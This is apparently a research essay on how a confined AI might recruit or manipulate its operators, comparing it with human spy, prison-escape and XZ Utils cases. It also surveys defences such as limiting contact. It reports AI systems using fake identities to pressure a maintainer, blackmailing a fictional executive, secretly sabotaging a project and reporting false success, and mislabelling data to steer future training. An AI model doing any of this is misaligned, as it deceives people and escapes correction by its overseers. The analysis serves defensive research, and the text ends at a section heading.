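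These tests measure obedience, so a model that argues for root access on a researcher's orders hasn't shown that it wants root access. The results are more relevant to the danger that someone who already wants an AI released will use a model to persuade colleagues. Most of these models would have helped, though they made fewer attempts to persuade as longer conversations drifted.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

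In July 2026 a model was much more persistent, though nobody had told it to persuade anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could hack into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in the most serious run Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. It then invented several identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model then called the problem an "honest mistake",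 appeared to fix it, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved it, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

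The maintainer was in much the same position as an operator who approves changes to an AI's permissions, and the model was trying to make the maintainer an unwitting accomplice. AISI found that the model was trying to finish its assignment, not to get released, and that no model attempted to break out of the test environment. Some runs had faulty instructions that seemed to rule out any permitted solution, though the model also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The incident shows that a model with a hard task may treat a person's refusal as another obstacle, much as OpenAI's models apparently treated their test environment the same month.

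AISI researchers later recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how they added facts to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack every time, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions. A developer therefore can't simply ask a model whether it would deceive an operator and rely on the answer.

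Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was part of the simulation. It cited, among other things, the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it could mislead a monitoring system, because the model's notes would make the attack look acceptable.

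Some newer models did better. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the recreated incident. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attacked more often than its predecessors, sometimes using fake identities. Better monitoring could have caught the original incident sooner, whatever the model's motives. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the failure common to this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring.

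A model has also pressured a software maintainer outside any test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him personally to make him reconsider. The agent's owner had configured it, so the model may not be solely responsible for the attack.

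### Threats and sabotage in simulations

Models have gone further with simulated people. In experiments that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025, a model working as an office assistant learned from company emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Models from several developers threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. They were trying to avoid shutdown, not to gain release, but their threats make blackmail by an AI more than a theoretical concern. Anthropic has since reported much better behaviour in these tests.

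Their 2026 study included a fictional project at an AI company to change what a model could say about its own inner states. The model helping with the project had objected on behalf of the model under study, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that open resistance would fail, secretly disabled the procedure, and reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked specific questions about the run. Most other models interfered openly in some runs, and only one ever hid it.

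After failing to convince its colleagues in this scenario, the model bypassed them when it could have tried harder to persuade them. This suggests that an AI may turn to a human accomplice only when it can't do the job itself.

Other simulations in the study are closer to recruitment. In these, models coached people to disclose confidential information. Lynch and colleagues describe these people as whistleblowers, so the models were apparently trying to expose something rather than escape. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some, so their counts show what models can do under pressure but are a poor guide to how often they do it in ordinary use.

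### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, who worked at Google, is the best-known person to take a model's side. In 2021 he began talking to LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, to check whether it produced hate speech, and he came to believe that it was a person. Google's managers rejected his claims, so in June 2022 he took them to The Washington Post and published an edited conversation with LaMDA. Google had already put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and it dismissed him in July.

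In the published conversation, LaMDA said that it was a person and that being switched off would be like death. But Lemoine had raised the subject himself, by telling LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. He also told Wired that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer, and that he had invited one to his home to talk to it. When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine replied that she had never treated it like one. That probably explains its answer, but it weakens his case, because a chatbot that changes its account of itself to suit each listener provides little evidence of what it is.

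Lemoine was also an ordained priest, and said he had reached his conclusion as a priest and not as a scientist. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. One in several hundred is a low rate, but an AI may need to persuade only one person to release it.

Lemoine tried to change Google's treatment of LaMDA through argument, publicity and the law. He broke a rule in doing so, but there is no sign that he tried to copy LaMDA or give it more access. His case shows that an employee who tests a model can become its advocate, even when the model is far weaker than current ones. It doesn't show that such an advocate would secretly remove restrictions, which a company would find much harder to notice than an employee going to the newspapers.

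### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Many more people took the side of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. When OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored it for paying customers about a day later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about the model.

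In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model after all. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this was probably several hundred thousand people. About 20,000 people signed a petition to keep it, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February.

The campaign, known as Keep4o, was still going eight months later. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes users asking for the model's return during Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit. On 7 October a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights. He asked only for the finished model, comparing this to wanting the dish and not the recipe. Software developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid programming service, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*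 (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

Publishing GPT-4o's weights would be the least reversible way to release it, whereas keeping it on sale has little to do with containment. The danger would be small in this case, since other developers already publish the weights of more capable models. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o obsolete enough to retire but valuable enough to lock up forever. People could become just as fond of a dangerous model, and the same argument would apply to it, but its developer might be keeping it locked up because it isn't safe to publish.

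A company can meet part of the demand without releasing anything. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This addresses the fear that a model will be lost for good, but doesn't let anyone talk to the model.

GPT-4o contributed to the campaign to save it mainly through its warm manner, which many users liked, although in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. Some users had come to rely on it for work or company. There is no good evidence that the model set out to organise the campaign, which was the work of users who had become attached to it.

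People sometimes campaign against a retirement without being attached to a model. When OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's older voice modes in December 2026, the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) gave practical, professional, educational and accessibility reasons for keeping one of them. People have long complained when companies discontinue products they rely on, and some Keep4o supporters were probably doing the same.

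The successful protest of August 2025 shows that customers can quickly change a company's mind when the company loses little by giving in. The failure of the later one suggests that a devoted minority has much less influence once most users have moved on. Neither campaign asked OpenAI to drop a safety restriction it considered essential, so neither shows how a company would respond to that demand.

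### People who acted for a chatbot

The GPT-4o campaigners mostly wanted to keep something they liked, but other users have acted on ideas that a chatbot encouraged. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises The Verge's report on "spiralism", a pattern that the researcher Adele Lopez found across thousands of conversations. Users described contact with a mystical force called the Spiral and felt a duty to tell others about it, and their message included AI rights. Some started newsletters or websites, and others built custom chatbots to keep the doctrine going.

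In Lopez's account, the chatbots recruited these users, though "recruited" describes the effect of the conversations better than any known intention. A chatbot that goes along with whatever interests the user will develop a mystical theme with someone who responds to it. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* likewise attributes some users' delusions to chatbots that affirmed or encouraged their grandiose or paranoid ideas. The recruits weren't very effective, since many of their accounts attracted little or no response. Some seemed to be writing for the data that will train future models, which might influence those models slightly.

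A chatbot also helped to start a campaign group, the United Foundation of AI Rights. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the Texan businessman Michael Samadi set up the small organisation with a chatbot he called Maya. The idea grew out of his conversations with GPT-4o, which appeared to encourage it and chose the group's name. Samadi decided to start the group and contributed everything else that made it a real organisation. It wants to protect AIs from deletion and forced obedience. Groups like this may matter most if they influence later rules. A law against "forced obedience", for example, could make containment illegal.

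In 2025, CNN reported that James, a father from New York State, had spent nearly $1,000 on computer equipment to move ChatGPT to his basement because he believed it was conscious. He called this freeing "the digital God from its prison". ChatGPT helped him choose the equipment. When James told his wife he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, ChatGPT praised this as a good disguise. He had already wondered whether AI might be conscious, but he said he had no history of delusions. He came to see the episode as a delusion after reading about another user's similar experience.

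James could never have succeeded, because he had no access to the weights, which were on OpenAI's computers. But he accepted a mission, spent his own money and deceived someone close to him. This took only weeks of ChatGPT agreeing with a man who was interested in the idea, not superhuman persuasion. An employee with access to the weights could do far more damage in the same state of mind, unless colleagues talked them out of it first.

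Attachment to a chatbot can also put staff in danger. In 2025 Alexander Taylor, a Florida man with serious mental illness, came to believe that OpenAI had killed a being he knew through ChatGPT, and he threatened the company's executives. Police later shot him dead when he ran at them with a knife. His illness probably had far more to do with the threats than anything ChatGPT said, but companies still have to protect their staff from such threats.

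### The dispute over model welfare

Some people came to want better treatment for AI without a chatbot persuading them. Philosophers discussed whether machines could have moral status long before language models existed, and developers now have to decide how to act even though nobody can answer that question.

In October 2026 Anthropic, which remains highly uncertain about its models' moral status, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. The ban took effect in November and, Business Standard reported, covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. The argument for such a policy is that it would barely inconvenience users and would prevent a real wrong if the models can suffer.

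Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that AI systems aren't conscious and don't suffer. In a 2025 essay, he predicted that many people would nevertheless become convinced that AI is conscious and campaign for its rights. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he also considers protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control.

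That second claim could be true whether or not models are conscious, and there is some evidence for it. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction for ethical reasons. Some refusals concerned experiments designed to distress AI systems, and others concerned mass surveillance. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the prompt said that developers would penalise responses given the opposite label, it did so 3% of the time. It apparently chose labels to influence what future models would learn.

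Claude models did this much more often than models from other developers, as Suleyman's argument would predict. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison isn't fair. Clearer instructions also fixed most of the problem, and Opus 4.8 then gave the correct label 92% of the time. The simulated sabotage is evidence against Suleyman's argument, since the model that most often interfered in secret came from Google, which hasn't published a document comparable to Anthropic's constitution.

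A company could also make rules about how customers treat a model without telling the model in training that its welfare matters, although Anthropic's constitution does discuss Claude's possible moral status. Welfare policies might make containment more secure. Someone who believes a company ignores its models' possible suffering has a reason to free one, and that reason is weaker if the company takes the question seriously and lets staff raise it. Nobody has tested whether this effect is larger than the one Suleyman fears.

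Meanwhile, developers should not treat sincere moral concern as a sign that an AI has manipulated someone. A manipulated employee might express such concern, but so might many others who have simply thought about the question. Suppose that an AI has manipulated one employee in 1,000, that 90% of manipulated employees express concern about AI welfare, and that 20% of all other employees do too. Among those who express concern, the share who have been manipulated is

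(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.2) ≈ 0.0045,

or fewer than one in 200. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever manipulation is rare and the concern is fairly common. A company that investigated everyone who voiced it would mostly harass honest staff. Others would learn to keep quiet, including any who had noticed the AI saying something strange to them.

It is more useful to check whether anyone has granted access without approval, whatever they think about AI welfare.

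As of December 2026, there is no published case of a model deliberately recruiting a member of its developer's staff to free it. Developers might keep such a case secret, or fail to recognise it if the model asked only for permissions that seemed routine. But AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all disclosed embarrassing incidents, so frequent and clumsy attempts would probably have become public by now, though a rare and skilful one might not have.

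## How guards, officials and maintainers have been won over by other people

People have long talked trusted employees, including prison staff and people with access to state secrets, into breaking rules. An insider is a person with legitimate access who uses it against the organisation's rules. Unlike the volunteers in persuasion experiments, the insiders in these cases had real duties, and many lost their careers or their freedom.

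### Americans who spied

The US Defense Department set up a research centre on trust and betrayal in 1986, after the Navy radioman John Walker turned out to have been spying for some 20 years. The centre keeps a database of Americans who spied against their country. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 of them, drawing mostly on press reports, court papers and books.

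Of the 207 spies whose route into spying is known, 120 volunteered, often by phoning or walking into a foreign embassy, and 87 were recruited. A foreign intelligence service approached 57 of the recruits, a friend approached 22 and a relative approached 8. If AI accomplices followed the same pattern, a developer would have to worry about employees who look for a way to free or sell a model and employees whose colleagues ask them for help, as well as anyone the AI persuades directly.

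Herbig also recorded each person's only or strongest motive.

| Strongest motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Resentment, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Wanting to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These judgements were made from a distance, and Herbig warns that spies tend to give flattering explanations of their own motives once caught. Even money isn't a simple motive. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, said later that the money mattered because it showed he "was not a failure". Of the spies who began after 1990, 68% received no payment.

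Wanting to please someone was at least a minor motive for 22 of the 67 people in the most recent group, though it looks rare in the table. Many of them described what they did as helping a spouse, a friend or a struggling country. An operator who loosens a restriction for a likeable AI could easily see that as helping too.

Coercion hardly appears after 1980. Herbig thinks this is partly because two common threats stopped working, when the Iron Curtain fell and when homosexuality became more accepted. Burkett's article in the CIA's journal, *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, says that the agency's training discourages coercion because coerced agents are resentful and do as little as they can. That counts against the claim that blackmail is the most effective form of persuasion, at least for long-term work. Resentment might not matter, though, if an AI needed only one act from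 a frightened person.

### From a small favour to a secret

The recruits often began with something harmless. In the 2000s Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for Chinese intelligence, befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who hoped to become a consultant after retiring. According to Herbig, Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and covered his gambling. He also suggested that Bergersen could become a partner in a new defence firm. Then he asked for public reports, and later for restricted and classified ones. Bergersen believed that everything was going to Taiwan, a friendly government. A hidden FBI camera recorded Bergersen saying that he would go to jail if anyone found out, while Kuo promised only to take notes.

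Bergersen therefore knew he was breaking the rules but was wrong about who benefited. An operator could likewise bend a rule to rescue a project without knowing that the AI wanted the access for something else.

Kuo's other source, James Fondren, began writing papers for a client of Kuo's before he had any secrets to give. Fondren was a retired Air Force officer trying to set up a consultancy, and the client Kuo found him paid $800 to $1,500 for each opinion paper. He never had another client. When Fondren went back to work for the government in 2001 and regained his Top Secret clearance, he kept writing the papers, and some of them now contained classified information. Similarly, an AI company's future leaders may already have spent years talking to its models before they take over.

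The first serious breach makes the next one easier to ask for. Burkett tells how Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 intending to make a single sale for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who dealt with him, paid him, then said his one concern was keeping Ames safe, and for that he needed to know who inside the KGB might tell the CIA about him. Ames wrote a list of names. The story comes from Cherkashin's memoir, so he may have polished it, but the reasoning works whoever uses it, because someone who has broken a rule and the person who asked them to break it both want to hide it.

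A recruit's relationship with his handlers can become a reward in itself. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, passed documents to Moscow on and off for 15 years and grew anxious whenever his handlers failed to reply. In 2000 he wrote "I hate silence" in a letter he left for them in a park. Later that year he called himself "inveterately loyal".

### What colleagues noticed

Of the 155 people in Herbig's study who managed to pass on information, 56 did so for at least five years. Lasting that long has become less common, but 12 of the 48 who began after 1990 did.

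Their colleagues were sometimes well placed to notice. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material without permission. Many of them are probably also in Herbig's database, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. In 74 of the 83 cases, there was no evidence that the person had taken the job to steal. A setback at work, such as a demotion, contributed to the decision in 20 cases. In 21 cases, the person told somebody who wasn't involved, usually a friend or colleague.

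Jaros and colleagues found 32 cases in which somebody noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of them somebody reported it. Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, found that staff in 20 government agencies very rarely reported one another. The two findings are compatible because Jaros and colleagues worked from public sources, and a report that leads to an arrest is much more likely to reach a newspaper than a suspicion somebody kept to themselves. The true share who speak up is probably well below 23 in 32.

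Staff told Wood and Marshall-Mies that they would report a clear threat to security, but they disliked informing on a colleague over drinking, debt or a bad marriage, where they couldn't see the connection to security. People can miss even a clear threat if there is an innocent explanation. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a member of Walker's spy ring, saw him copying a sensitive communications line without permission and knew he took classified papers home, but they assumed he was keeping up with his work. By contrast, the supervisor of Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who spied for Israel, already distrusted him when a colleague reported seeing him carry a package of Top Secret material to a car late on a Friday afternoon.

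An engineer who gives an AI more access than it should have would usually look like Whitworth did, a busy person taking a shortcut.

### The Clinton prison escape

On the night of 5 June 2015, two murderers, David Sweat and Richard Matt, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in New York State, with help from two employees. The state's inspector general published a 150-page report the following year, based on more than 175 interviews. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*, those interviewed included Sweat and Joyce Mitchell, the employee who helped most.

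Mitchell was a civilian who supervised prisoners in a tailor shop. She had worked at the prison since 2008 and grown close to both men. She later told police she had enjoyed their attention and the thought of a different life. The Belfer Center's *The Dannemora Prison Break*, written before the inspector general's report came out, says that the prison had investigated her relationship with Sweat some time earlier. The prison separated them but took no disciplinary action. Nobody seems to have watched her more carefully afterwards, although she was still in contact with Matt.

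She contacted people outside the prison for the two men and helped them manipulate other staff. Eventually she brought in hacksaw blades and chisels. Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* reports that she hid the blades in frozen hamburger meat. The smuggling took little skill because, as WRVO (2016) reported, the rule that guards should routinely search employees' belongings had lapsed.

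Gene Palmer, a guard with more than 25 years' experience, carried the meat from the tailor shop to Matt's cell, apparently without knowing what was inside. Matt and Sweat gave Palmer paintings and tips about other prisoners. In return, he gave them paint, pliers and a screwdriver and let Sweat onto the catwalk behind the cells. The tips must have made this easier to justify, since knowing what prisoners are up to is part of a guard's job. Operators likewise get help with their work from the AI they are supposed to contain.

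In a summary quoted by WTSP, the inspector general distinguishes Mitchell's "willful, criminal conduct" from Palmer's "reckless actions". Mitchell knowingly helped the escapees, while Palmer helped them largely without knowing it.

Sweat then spent about 85 nights out of his cell, finding and cutting a way through the tunnels under the prison. Guards should have made more than 400 bed checks on those nights, according to the summary quoted by Courthouse News. The rules required guards to see each prisoner's skin, but the guards let prisoners sleep completely covered, so a dummy under a blanket was enough to pass the check. AP reported that the inspector general also found careless cell searches and poor supervision of civilian staff. Nobody had escaped from Clinton since the Civil War, and the Belfer Center thinks this record had led the staff to believe that nobody would.

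Mitchell had agreed to drive the getaway car. On the night of the escape, she had a panic attack and went to hospital. Even someone this deeply involved refused the last and most frightening request, but by then the prisoners had their tools and were on their way out. After a three-week manhunt, police shot Matt dead and captured Sweat.

Escapes like this are very rare, but forbidden relationships between staff and prisoners are more common. The criminologist James Marquart and two colleagues examined roughly 500 such cases from one prison system in the American South between 1995 and 1998. These were only the cases that managers discovered, and such relationships don't necessarily lead to smuggling, let alone an escape.

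It was not unusual that two employees were involved. The Belfer Center cites a Sandia National Laboratories study of 23 elaborate thefts, in which it was more common for several insiders to take part than just one. Yet in a survey of 22 nuclear security experts, 14 considered a small group of insiders to be either not a credible threat or only a modestly credible one. This is worrying for anyone relying on a two-person rule, because two insiders working together can defeat it.

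### The takeover of XZ Utils

In the XZ Utils case, the trusted person did nothing wrong. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that comes with most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it for years, almost alone and without pay.

In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, useful change, and more followed. The next spring, two other accounts began complaining on its public mailing list. One, Jigar Kumar, wrote that nothing would improve until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The other account, Dennis Ens, expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand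 the project over.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the program directly, and became its main contributor during 2023. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way in that would have let whoever held the right key run commands on many Linux computers without logging in. Jia Tan also urged Linux distributors to adopt the new version quickly.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. He published his discovery on 29 March, before the new version had reached most of the computers it might have affected. Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan. Kumar and Ens left almost no other trace online, so they were probably invented to put pressure on Collin.

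This compromise came through a change of personnel, and the successor did the harm. Neither screening Collin nor watching him for broken rules would have revealed anything. He was an honest, overworked maintainer who accepted help, as managers tell overworked people to do, from someone who had been doing good work for months.

Someone trying to free an AI could copy this without asking an operator to loosen a restriction. They could wear down a strict reviewer with complaints about delay and praise a more accommodating colleague as the obvious replacement. Claude Mythos 5 made a cruder and much more hurried attempt in July 2026, when it invented identities to press a maintainer to approve one piece of code, rather than to get a new maintainer appointed. The attempt failed.

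### How well the comparison fits an AI

Gradual recruitment followed a similar course in most of these cases. The recruiter first gave the insider something, whether dinners, paintings or working code, and asked for little in return. The insider came to value or depend on the relationship, and the requests grew while the people who should have been checking stopped doing so. But most of the spies volunteered, so training them to recognise recruiters would not have stopped them.

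Intelligence specialists already take seriously the idea that AI could do this kind of recruiting. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report from the American think tank SCSP, discusses how AI might use persuasive dialogue at each stage of recruiting human agents. An AI could talk to every member of a team at once, remember what each of them complained about, and never get tired or bored. Kuo had to cultivate his sources over years of meals and trips. Inventing Kumar and Ens took somebody real effort, but an AI with internet access could produce a hundred such critics in an afternoon.

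Patience is a less certain advantage. About 28 months passed between Jia Tan's first change and the backdoor. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for only 21 months, which is unusually long for a model. A model's campaign would end when the developer replaced it, unless the replacement had the same aim and had information about the campaign. Human spy agencies can continue a campaign when an officer leaves because they keep files and hand their agents on to new officers.

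A contained AI also has no shared social life with its operators. It can't go to Las Vegas with them or offer to run away with someone, as Sweat and Matt did. It can't easily protect an accomplice either, which is what Cherkashin offered Ames. This handicap is real but smaller than it seems. Collin knew Jia Tan only through text, and Hanssen stayed attached to his handlers through letters, despite long silences. The cases of spies who were never paid also suggest that a recruiter doesn't always need to offer much.

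The operators' greatest advantage should be that they can record every word the AI says. No prison records every conversation between a guard and a prisoner, and Kuo's early dinners with Bergersen left no transcript. But a log helps only if somebody reads it looking for manipulation, preferably months of it together. The messages that pushed Collin towards sharing control were on a public mailing list, and nobody recognised them as an attack until Freund had found the backdoor. Taken one by one, they were the sort of rude complaints that volunteers get every week.

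The Belfer Center compared prisons with nuclear plants and pointed out three differences. Nuclear material doesn't try to escape. Prison staff have to keep criminals in, whereas nuclear staff have to keep them out. And security is a prison's main purpose, but at a nuclear plant it competes with other goals. An AI company may have the difficulties of both, because its AI might try to get out while thieves try to get in, and security has to compete with shipping products.

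### The people who said no

All of these cases are failures, because investigators rarely write up the recruitment attempts that people resisted. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the Americans in Herbig's study. Her database would look the same whether they made 60 approaches to get those 57, which would suggest that nearly everyone is corruptible, or 50,000, which would suggest that hardly anyone is. Millions of Americans have held security clearances since 1947, which makes 209 known spies seem very few, but nobody knows how many of those millions a capable recruiter tried to recruit.

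The missing cases also distort what can be learned from the known ones. Herbig notes that some spies have never been discovered, and they may have been better at it than those who were, so the figures for how long spies last could be too low. Some of those who were caught dealt only with undercover investigators posing as buyers. Of the 83 people studied by Jaros and colleagues, 28 dealt with such investigators at some point. The explanations people give for their own actions are also unreliable. Mitchell had good reason to say that two cunning men had manipulated her, which may well be true but was also her best defence.

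Refusals are occasionally recorded. Soon after Freund's discovery, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many widely used JavaScript projects, announced that it had received a similar series of emails. The senders, who had done little for the project in question, wanted to become its maintainers so that they could fix urgent but unspecified security problems. The foundation didn't give them access. It suspected a takeover attempt partly because people in the field had just read about Lasse Collin.

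## Protecting the people who operate a confined AI

Banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear plants have spent decades trying to stop outsiders from corrupting their employees, and an AI developer can borrow most of their methods. Security professionals call this work personnel security. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes it as immature and somewhat neglected compared with cyber security, and says that many of its practices have little empirical support. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that practitioners also struggle to find valid signs that an employee is becoming a risk. Nobody seems to have published a test of these practices against an AI trying to recruit its operators, so the case for each rests on reasoning and evidence from other fields.

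### Does existing guidance count the AI as a recruiter?

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 ways to steal an AI company's technical know-how, including bribery, extortion and seduction. The experts they consulted gave attacks through people the highest priority. The report describes five levels of security, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the level below and including all the measures of the lower levels.

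| RAND level | Attacker | Examples of measures for staff added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Security training, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee | Background checks on new staff, random spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | A leading state's standard operations | Access that requires two people, job rotation, compulsory holidays, a duty to report relationships |
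| 5 | A leading state's top priorities | Government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly living on site |

The attackers in this table are all people. The report treats AI as a route for leaks, such as a coding assistant that shows restricted material to the wrong employee, but not as something that might recruit an employee. RAND based this scale largely on an attacker's staff and budget, so an AI would be hard to place on it. An AI may have neither and still be in daily contact with the whole company.

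*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading AI companies at about level 3. If this outsider's estimate is right, many of them may not yet have the staff measures that RAND adds at level 4.

Other publications treat the AI itself as an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most American government rules on insiders cover only people, and recommends that agencies test and monitor AI models much as they vet and monitor staff. It notes that models now have access to employees with security clearances, but it doesn't discuss models recruiting those employees, and it classifies blackmail as a kind of leak. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which reports the experiments in which models threatened a fictional executive, comes closer to describing recruitment, because those models were trying to make a person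 do something for them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, has a chapter on personnel security but also lists the subject among its open questions.

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) address recruitment most directly in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, which they wrote in a mentorship programme for new researchers, not for a developer. They argue that a model could bribe or blackmail employees, or turn them into sincere advocates for its freedom, and that they might then help it copy its weights out of the company, knowingly or not. They propose several defences but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown they work.

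### Limiting contact

The simplest way to protect people from an AI is to keep most of them from talking to it. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors proposed rules for an AI that only answers questions. Only a few people should ask it questions, the questions should be narrow and the answers short, and nobody should hold long, undirected conversations with it. Resetting the AI between sessions would keep it from building on what it had learned about the people questioning it.

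Roman Yampolskiy's "safe questions" are stricter. Roughly, a question is safe if people could eventually have answered it themselves and would be content to act on any of the possible answers. For example, a laboratory with two promising cancer drugs and enough money to develop one could ask the AI which to choose. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes a version that allows only a small number of yes-or-no questions and shuffles the answers before anyone sees them. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 messages, which leaves little room for argument compared with a single reply in an ordinary conversation.

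When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to answering at human speed and length, it became less persuasive but still tied with coached expert debaters. A 50-word limit therefore gives operators modest protection, and a one-word limit would probably give them strong protection, though nobody has tested that.

The evidence for resets is more indirect. In an earlier experiment, telling a model about the person it was talking to barely made it more persuasive, so wiping its memory may not weaken its arguments much. A reset should do more to interrupt slow campaigns like those that recruited some spies, and to prevent blackmail, because the AI would have to remember a secret to use it. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which a weaker but more trusted AI deletes personal details about staff from the model's memory. The weaker AI would sometimes delete things the model needs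 for its work.

They also suggest having another AI rewrite the model's messages to remove emotional and rhetorical language while keeping the meaning. This might help against flattery and guilt trips, but they expect it to do little against sound arguments or false claims. The persuasion experiments support that expectation, because the number of factual claims seemed to explain most of AI's advantage, and a faithful rewrite keeps every claim. Another AI could instead challenge the model's claims before an employee sees them, but checking all of them would take too many resources.

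Strict limits remove most of what makes a model useful. Babcock and colleagues thought that a company using the heaviest containment would fall behind its competitors. Developers also depend on their own newest models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use these models internally for weeks or months before releasing them publicly, and that Anthropic staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A developer could keep the strictest limits for the first weeks of testing, when it knows least about a model, and then relax them. But a model trying to get out of confinement would have a strong reason to behave well until the limits were relaxed.

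Limits on contact can also miss channels that people don't think of as conversation. An AI that writes software also writes comments, error messages and reports that people read. Babcock and colleagues worried about messages reaching untrained people, who may not realise that an ordinary action like plugging something in could release the AI. Contractors are another gap. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

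### Transcript review by people who never talk to the AI

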